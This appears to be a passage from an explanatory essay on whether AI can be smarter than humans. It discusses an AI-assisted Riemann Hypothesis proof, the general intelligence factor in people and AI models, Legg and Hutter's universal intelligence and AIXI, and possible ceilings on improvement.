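The in-principle reading fails here, as it does for every formal proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), borrows a comparison with a library of every possible book, in which Alpöge found the volume containing the proof. If each line has 50 characters from a set of 100, there are about 10^7,600,000 possible texts as long as the compact edition, so nobody could find the proof in practice by writing them all out.

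Experts had expected the problem to last much longer. Williams reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems because they are fairly sure that a solution needs either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October Tao said the problem was still out of AI's reach and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement.

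These forecasts show that the proof was a surprise, which is weak evidence of qualitatively superhuman thinking. A forecast of around 2050, taken literally, even suggests that the usual number of mathematicians, with AI's help, might have needed only a few more decades. The practical reading holds only if a far larger and better-organised group would fail without AI's help.

The 167 years of failure are also a weaker test than they seem. If a hundred people had worked on nothing else since 1859, they would have put in about 17,000 person-years, less than a tenth of the labour of DeepMind's comparison group. One of the few people known to have spent years on a full proof is Alessandro Masullo, whose 940-page draft, written without AI, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), about ninety people and their coding agents translated Masullo's draft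 into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo's attempt shows how hard the problem was for one person, but it is weak evidence of what tens of thousands of people could do together.

Tao had thought a proof might come from either new mathematics or a new connection, and early signs point to a new connection. Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. After a first look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast project connecting number theory with the study of symmetry (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says it draws on most of the number theory of the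 last 50 years (reported in Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth by mapping five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people. He used software to divide mathematics into 35 fields, based on about 30,000 highly cited papers, and to assign each step of a proof to a field. The Riemann proof was the broadest by this measure, with steps in 12 fields. When one of its steps used another, the two were from different fields 29% of the time, the highest share of the five. The other four included OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

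Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting. It classified each file by its name and the names of the results inside, and it used an even rougher method for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Alpöge's version is also padded, and a proof that is 50 times too long may draw on fields it doesn't need. Running the same analysis on Sernau's version would show whether the proof still draws on as many fields.

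If it does, the proof may be a real example of a connection that specialists miss but a single mind with all their knowledge can see. But these fields are closer together than geology and contract law in the earlier example. The Langlands program exists to connect them, and its researchers already talk to one another. A large group chosen to cover all of these fields, with ten years to work on the problem, would have had a much better chance than the scattered people who tried.

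It's also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the machine. Alpöge had studied number theory for years with this problem in mind, and he steered Claude to the right starting point. Calegari says he doesn't know how to judge Alpöge's achievement, or how much of his success with AI comes from skill and how much from access to better models. So we can't infer from the proof what Claude could have found alone. Plausibly, nobody would have found it soon without AI, but no group comparable to DeepMind's has ever tried.

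### An attack that experts missed and then accepted

A result from July 2026 shows that people can miss something for years and accept it almost immediately once they see it. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-safe digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. Cryptographers measure this strength in bits, and each bit lost halves an attacker's work. A drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of guesses from about 3 × 10³⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁹.

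Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The designers knew the scheme better than anyone and had strong reason to look for a mistake, so they had probably followed the argument well enough to see that it worked.

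The attack clearly fails the comprehension reading. It gives only limited support to the practical reading, because the reviewers of one candidate scheme are a tiny group compared with DeepMind's. Still, the reviewers spent two years looking for exactly this kind of flaw, which is a fairer test than most, and they missed what one person and a machine found in days.

### Why is the theorem true?

People accepted the result of the Riemann proof before they could follow the argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett). He said this within days of the release. The comprehension reading allows for patient teaching, which had hardly begun by then.

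Some philosophers doubt that such a proof is what mathematicians want. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. They could share those ideas, and other mathematicians could in principle check the argument without trusting anybody. A formal proof can make a theorem certain without giving people any of this. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may therefore need a new ideal of proof, which requires proofs to be intelligible to people.

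This is a good argument about the purpose of mathematics, but it leaves open whether people could understand the proof if they worked at it. The number theorist Brian Conrad argued similarly, calling it outrageous for Alpöge to release a proof that he didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, because the alternative was to throw the proof away. Now that the proof exists, others can learn from it, and Calegari ends his post by saying that the work on the hypothesis can begin.

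Three months earlier, in August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that mathematicians might soon face a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, absorbing it into other mathematicians' work, and putting it in textbooks in its most natural form. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so proofs may pile up faster than people can explain and absorb them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages, which he calls "proof digestion". He would treat even a computer-verified proof as incomplete if no human could properly explain it.

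Tao also gives a reason AI proofs can be hard to learn from even when every idea in them is within human reach. A human author usually leaves signs of where the difficulty was, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. AI tools often dwell on trivial points, hurry through the new ones and make everything look equally easy. A reader may get lost in such a proof only because those signs are missing.

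People started working through the Riemann proof within a day or two. By 22 November Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with three AI systems. It explains how the hypothesis follows from thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. McBurnett reports that Rubinstein later wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and that Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to further versions of the hypothesis, although its results depend on three published theorems.

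AI did much of this work, so it is weak evidence that people understand the proof. A model can shorten or extend an argument that its user can't follow. Written explanations can also differ from the code that a computer has checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas of the Riemann proof will take years.

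Mathematicians do seem able to grasp at least one of the proof's main ideas. Alpöge could describe the chain of √*X* lifts in a sentence, and he expected other number theorists to see at once why it was startling, though they would still need to learn why it works.

### Length and depth

A commenter on Persiflage points out that mathematicians already accept a theorem whose full proof nobody understands. That theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians proved it over several decades, in roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

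Someone studying ten pages a day would need about four years to read the classification and more than 16 years to read 60,000 pages. Length alone can therefore prevent any one person from understanding a whole proof. The people who wrote each part of the classification understood that part, so it contains no idea beyond human understanding.

The Riemann proof has no such guarantee, because nobody has read the 17 million lines and Claude supplied many of the steps. Shortening the proof helps to separate the difficulty caused by its length from the difficulty caused by its depth. If a written version shrank in the same proportion as the code, the 300,000-line edition would be about 1,000 pages. The estimate is rough because each line of the shorter code may contain more, but an expert could study that many pages in a few months.

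Anything people still could not understand would then have to be difficult for some other reason. Zador suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads. Even a short proof might not fit if one of its steps related more things at once than working memory can hold. The best candidate for an idea beyond human comprehension would be a step that experts could check line by line but could not explain after years of study. Nobody has identified such a step in the Riemann proof, but people had barely started to look in the first two weeks.

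## Ranking AI models on a single scale

*Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy and leading AI models sometimes get wrong. It came out four days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It is hard to say whether a system that can help prove a famous theorem but miscounts mugs is smarter than a person, and some sceptics think the comparison has no clear meaning.

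### The case against a ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and nobody has a measurement that does this. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, but few people would rank squirrels above humans for that. Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of mind that each beat us at something, but no single machine that beats us at everything, because he thinks every design involves trade-offs.

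Other sceptics deny that even human intelligence is general. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If somebody cut a baby's fibres and reconnected them in a random but fixed order, all the information would still reach the brain. But LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image.

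Yampolskiy also quotes François Chollet, another AI researcher, who thinks that human intelligence is general only within the range of tasks that matter to humans. For example, people are much worse at finding the longest route through a set of points than at finding the shortest, and when looking for the longest they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Intelligence tests don't reveal such weaknesses because they contain only tasks that humans can do.

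In December 2025 Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be equally good at everything, but Hassabis thinks a brain is general because it could in principle learn almost anything, given enough time, memory and data. This is close to the universality of a clerk with pencil and paper. A system can be general in this sense and still do very badly in practice, so the two men are partly disagreeing about what "general" means.

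LeCun's and Chollet's examples aren't evidence against superhuman minds. If people are specialised, there are probably tasks on which a different mind could do much better. Chollet himself sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper bound.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and any choice of how to weight them is arbitrary. One formula might score a system at 3.56, while an equally plausible formula might produce a very different score.

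They call AI "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, as when KataGo overlooks a surrounded ring of stones. They think such mistakes don't prove a general lack of intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove one in humans. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that an AI system has the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

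Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly. Researchers can measure how strongly these abilities correlate.

### The general factor in human testing

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained it. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) report an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 between people's scores on different tests, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also report that a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

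In the simplest method, the general factor is a weighted sum of the test scores, with weights that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the share of the variation it captures is:

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

When every pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.5, the general factor accounts for 54% of the variance in scores, compared with 8% when the tests are uncorrelated. The general factor therefore summarises the correlations without explaining them.

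In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that such a factor can appear without any single underlying ability. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent elements, each working well or badly, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250 elements, so their scores correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. This is close to the figure for humans, although no element affects every test. The general factor in this model roughly measures how many of a person's elements work well.

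Spearman's and Thomson's accounts can predict the same correlations, so we can't tell which is right from a general factor alone. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause. Thomson's followers accept the first but reject the second.

### The general factor in AI models

AI models show the same pattern on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 language models and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. Krakauer also found a single dominant factor, as did Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*.

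| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All three figures are higher than the human one, but the choice of tests may explain some of the difference. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from the same collection of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. Many were also much longer than human tests, which makes scores more reliable and raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human figure.

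Progress over time also inflates the general factor. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so scores on different tests will correlate strongly in a sample that mixes old and new models. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

Krakauer suspects that models have become more specialised since September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. On four tests, the factor's share fell from 92% among eight earlier models to 64% among four later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

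Krakauer also finds that after removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between tests are negative, with an average of −0.24, and concludes that the factor had masked specialisation. But this average is mostly an effect of the method. The factor gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so removing it forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one test must then be below zero on others, which makes the correlations average about −1/4 whatever the models are like. The tests that still correlate positively, such as competition mathematics and PhD-level science, are more informative.

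The research group Epoch AI ranks models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several, and gives a model more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The size of a gap between two scores depends partly on modelling assumptions, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out.

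Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the data behind the index and finds that one dimension captures about half the variation. This is less than in the other studies, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied. A second dimension, barely distinguishable from noise, separates models that are good at long practical tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from the rest. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

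Epoch AI considers two explanations for the main dimension. Models might have one deep ability, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. Or they might have many unrelated abilities, and companies work on all of them because customers want them all. The second explanation resembles Thomson's, with separate investments in place of separate mental elements. Claudiness is slight evidence for it, since Anthropic's work on practical programming apparently didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A single number can usefully summarise today's models under either explanation, but under the second it might no longer do so if companies began to specialise.

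### Adding people to the ranking

The correlations among AI models don't show that people belong on the same scale. In *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added nine groups of people to the data, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark and close to chance on PhD-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single score can't reproduce both patterns, so the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy before it could rank people and models on one scale.

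With those benchmarks included again, the analysis used four dimensions. At the end of August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks, and behind experts on abstract puzzles. The fourth dimension consisted of older tests that nobody had given to the newest models. These comparisons with humans are uncertain, because 94% of the possible scores were missing and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The conclusion that one dimension is too few is more secure, because the four-dimensional version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-dimensional version.

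People and models can also find different parts of the same task difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues tested 11 people and 10 models from 2025 on a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens. People mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, but scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a record of their moves. Several models had the same record and still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures.

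Newer models have fewer such weaknesses. On Humanity's First Exam, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when a question counted only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

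The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Oran Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. But the remaining mistakes aren't random, since 73% involve visual perception.

Weaknesses can disappear quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, Mowshowitz reports, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%, so it isn't obvious which model is better even on a single test. Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define the abstract-puzzle dimension, so the August comparison with experts may already be out of date.

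### Better at everything

The main reply to the sceptics is that one mind can be better than another without any single scale of intelligence. Suppose three minds have these scores out of ten:

| Mind | Proving theorems | Planning | Memory | Reading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

If model A is better than model B at every ability, A has the higher weighted total whenever no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Changing the units of measurement doesn't affect this, because A still scores higher on every ability.

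A and C can't be ranked in this way, because each is better at two of the four abilities. If all four count equally, A averages 7.5 and C averages 6.75. If planning and reading pictures count double, C averages 7.5 and A about 7.2. Somebody has to choose the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no choice is uniquely correct.

"Smarter than humans" therefore has at least one clear meaning, which is "better than every human at every ability." The many dimensions of intelligence that Kevin Kelly describes don't rule out such a mind, although they may make it rare. If twenty abilities were independent, the chance that one randomly chosen mind would beat another at all of them would be about one in a million. If every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the chance would be 1 in 21. That chance is the same whether the correlations come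 from a single general ability or from the overlap in Thomson's model.

Kelly's argument from trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. Trade-offs limit what a designer can do with fixed resources, but a machine with much more memory and computing power than a brain might be better at many things at once. To be superhuman, it only has to beat people, not every specialised machine. Yampolskiy points out that a single AI system could contain many algorithms and choose among them, so a general system could use a chess program to play chess.

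Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI systems work differently from brains. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such exceptions, because it requires AI to outperform people only in "virtually all" domains of interest. But someone then has to decide which domains matter, and that brings back the problem of choosing weights.

Quality superintelligence doesn't depend on solving that problem. A mind could find a plan that no number of fast humans would find and still be worse than a child at counting mugs. Yampolskiy thinks an AI system could be dangerous even if it were superior to people in only a few strategic domains. Even Kelly, who would call new kinds of minds "different" rather than "smarter", expects them to help solve problems that human intelligence can't solve alone.

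## A definition of intelligence that has a maximum

Anyone who ranks minds on a single scale has to decide how much each ability counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every such decision is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a rule that doesn't start from human interests. An agent's score is its average reward over every task a computer could set, and tasks with shorter descriptions count for more. One idealised agent has the highest possible score, so intelligence in this sense has a maximum.

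### The score

Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. It takes turns with an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In chess, for example, the environment consists of the board and the opponent, and it pays a reward for winning. The score is:

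Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment, which fixes the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
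- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, called its Kolmogorov complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

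Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the same button always gives a reward. In the second, the player has to alternate between two buttons to get a reward. The third is chess. The table compares a simple learner, which detects short patterns in its rewards, with a chess program that presses buttons at random in the first two environments. All the numbers are invented, and real descriptions would be much longer.

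| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.33** | **0.20** |

The learner wins although it can't play chess at all. The highest possible score here is 0.39, for an agent that gets every reward.

Legg and Hutter's score depends only on what an agent achieves, not on whether it uses a clever method or an impossibly large table of prepared answers. A huge team of fast humans could therefore get the same score as a single mind with better ideas, so the score doesn't distinguish quality of thought from speed or numbers.

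### AIXI

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes as a combination of an ideal predictor and an ideal planner. On each turn, AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ).
2. It rules out the programs that disagree with what has happened so far.
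3. For every possible plan, it works out the future rewards that the remaining programs predict, and averages them by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose two programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program predicts a reward only for pressing the left button and the longer one only for pressing the right, AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the shorter program and presses right.

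Planning matters when the best action brings no reward at first. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small reward every turn. Climbing brings no reward, but sliding down on the next turn brings a much larger one. An agent that looks only one turn ahead therefore never climbs.

AIXI has the highest average score, but it doesn't do best in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, so any sensible player soon says yes every time. But the man will shoot anybody who says yes to the 13th note, and nothing beforehand would reveal this to a sensible player or to AIXI. Somebody who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

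The predictor in AIXI comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, he published a limit on its errors 14 years later. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives a limit of this form:

expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The error on one prediction is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol. If the shortest description of the true process is 1,000 bits long, the total error over all predictions can't exceed about 693 on average, however many predictions there are. For a sequence of zeros and ones, a probability that is off by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the total, so the predictor can make a mistake that large only about 1,400 times on average, even in a trillion predictions.

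This limits how much error the predictor makes while it learns, but it can't remove chance. After enough tosses of a fair coin, the predictor gives heads a probability of about 50%. That is a perfect prediction by this measure, but anyone using it to guess the next toss will still be wrong half the time.

### Why nobody can build it

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever without any sign that they will. Hutter also describes a limited version that does at least as well as any agent with a program of at most *l* bits and a computing time of at most *t* per turn. It needs roughly t × 2^l per turn. For programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^l is about 10³⁰.

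In theory, people could still build an agent that scores as close to the maximum as they like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version of the score in which distant rewards count for little. An agent could therefore get nearly the highest score by following a stored table of AIXI's moves for a long enough opening period, but somebody would have to know those moves to make the table.

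The definition therefore gives intelligence a maximum, but it doesn't show how far below that maximum humans are. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score. They expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might do better across all environments.

It is also hard to compare AIXI with today's AI systems, because AIXI starts with no data. Genewein and colleagues point out that a large trained model might beat it on a particular set of tests. A fair comparison would first give AIXI all the model's training data.

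### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in a few bits. Legg and Hutter's score therefore needs a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs.

Any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes K by no more than the length of that program. This adds at most a fixed number of errors for Solomonoff's predictor, but it can completely change the ranking of agents. Suppose that, on a different machine, chess takes 1 bit to describe and the two button games take 5 and 6 bits. The chess program from the table would then score 0.52 and the learner 0.04.

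Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine can also ruin AIXI itself. They take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and construct a machine on which AIXI assigns about 99% probability to a world that behaves normally while AIXI follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again if AIXI breaks it once. While AIXI follows the rule, it sees exactly what it would see without the penalty, so it never gets evidence that the penalty isn't real. It expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from breaking the rule, so it keeps following the rule as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

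For example, AIXI might have to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, with a reward for each correct answer. On a badly chosen machine, it could stick to a rule that gets only a third of its predictions right, although tossing a coin would get half. For any rule that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, the same construction also gives a machine on which that rule scores almost the maximum.

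These machines are plainly artificial. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and they may be right for everyday comparisons. But nobody has found a principled way to decide which machines are natural. One could require that a standard machine be able to imitate the chosen one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

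More exploration would help AIXI escape a bad starting point. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that an agent that explores enough to learn any environment must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

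So each reference machine gives intelligence a maximum, but there is no single maximum for all of them. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights, which is the problem Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid. Some people also reject their use of Occam's razor to justify giving simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, supports measuring performance across many environments but not weighting them this way.

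### No free lunch

Kevin Kelly's claim that every kind of mind involves trade-offs resembles a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem. If all possible problems count equally, every method of prediction does equally well on average. Suppose someone has seen two ones in a binary sequence and must predict the third digit. The sequence could be 110 or 111. If both are equally likely, no method can be right more than half the time, and the same is true however many digits one has seen.

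Some critics concluded from the no free lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their score, because the score doesn't weight all environments equally. Equal weighting is also a strange assumption about the world. Fewer than one in 500 long strings of zeros and ones have a description even ten bits shorter than the string itself, so a world picked with equal weighting would almost certainly have no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) observes that patternless data are very rare in practice, and that a preference for simplicity is enough to learn from data with a simple structure. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out one mind being much better than another in the world we live in.

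But no agent can be better than another in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove this by considering a point where two agents make different choices. One computable environment can give full reward for the first agent's choice and none for the second's, and another can do the reverse, so each agent does better than the other in some environment. "Better than every human at every ability" therefore only makes sense for a limited list of abilities, such as those people care about.

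### The floor under a language model's errors

Language models also predict sequences, and they also face a limit. Researchers measure their errors by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the word-fragment that actually came next, averaged over a text. The loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, and a common formula for it is:

L = L∞ + a/N^α + b/D^β

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of fragments in the training text, and *a*, *b*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, which leaves L∞, the irreducible loss. This loss remains because text is partly unpredictable to its reader. If a stranger's letter says "I grew up in", the reader can't be sure which town comes next.

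Early estimates of this floor are now mainly of historical interest. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported that the best compression programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English text and that people could get down to about 1. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor, or irreducible loss, at 1.69 per fragment in natural-log units, which is about 0.6 bits per character at four characters per fragment. Their formula gives about 0.7 for their model Chinchilla, so Chinchilla was probably already better than people at predicting text. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same experiments in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got 1.82. Both figures are extrapolations, and nobody has measured the floor directly.

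The constants in the formula describe one way of training models, and a better method can change them. Some of what looks random may also be predictable to a better mind. The digits of π look random, but a short program can generate them. A fitted floor may therefore partly reflect the limits of the models used to estimate it.

A model's distance from the floor is also a poor measure of how much room it has to improve, because most fragments are easy and the hard ones barely affect the average. Suppose one fragment in 10,000 requires an insight, such as the key step of a proof, and a better model cuts the loss on those fragments from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0004, so a model could be very close to the floor and still miss nearly all the insights.

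### Units that go to infinity

Whether progress has a limit can depend on the units, as with Hutter's rescaled chess scores. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. A system that fails once every ten hours on average completes about 90% of one-hour tasks, and one that fails once every 100 hours completes about 99%. The time between failures can rise without limit, but the share of tasks completed can't exceed 100%. Even an infinite time between failures would only mean that the system never fails at such tasks.

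Ord compares this with the physics of black holes. An early mathematical description contained an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The evaluation group METR has a popular measure called the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Ord thinks it could similarly become infinite when a system handles every task of the kind in the test perfectly, even if the system still lacks creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

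Units also affect how fast progress seems. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same improvement in chess programs can be linear in Elo and exponential in the basic measure. But switching to a logarithm can't create or remove a ceiling, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Ord also points out that improvement could stop at several different ceilings:

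- **Intelligence itself:** even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- **Resources:** our solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware:** the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms:** the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
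- **Training data:** some knowledge is hard to put into words, so there may be too little data to learn it from.
- **The starting point:** an AI that improves itself might get stuck because of flaws it had at the beginning.

AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it is relevant only to the ceiling on intelligence itself. Ord warns that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes assume it would keep improving until it reached that ceiling. It might stop much earlier, and different systems might stop at different levels.

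### What physics and logic rule out

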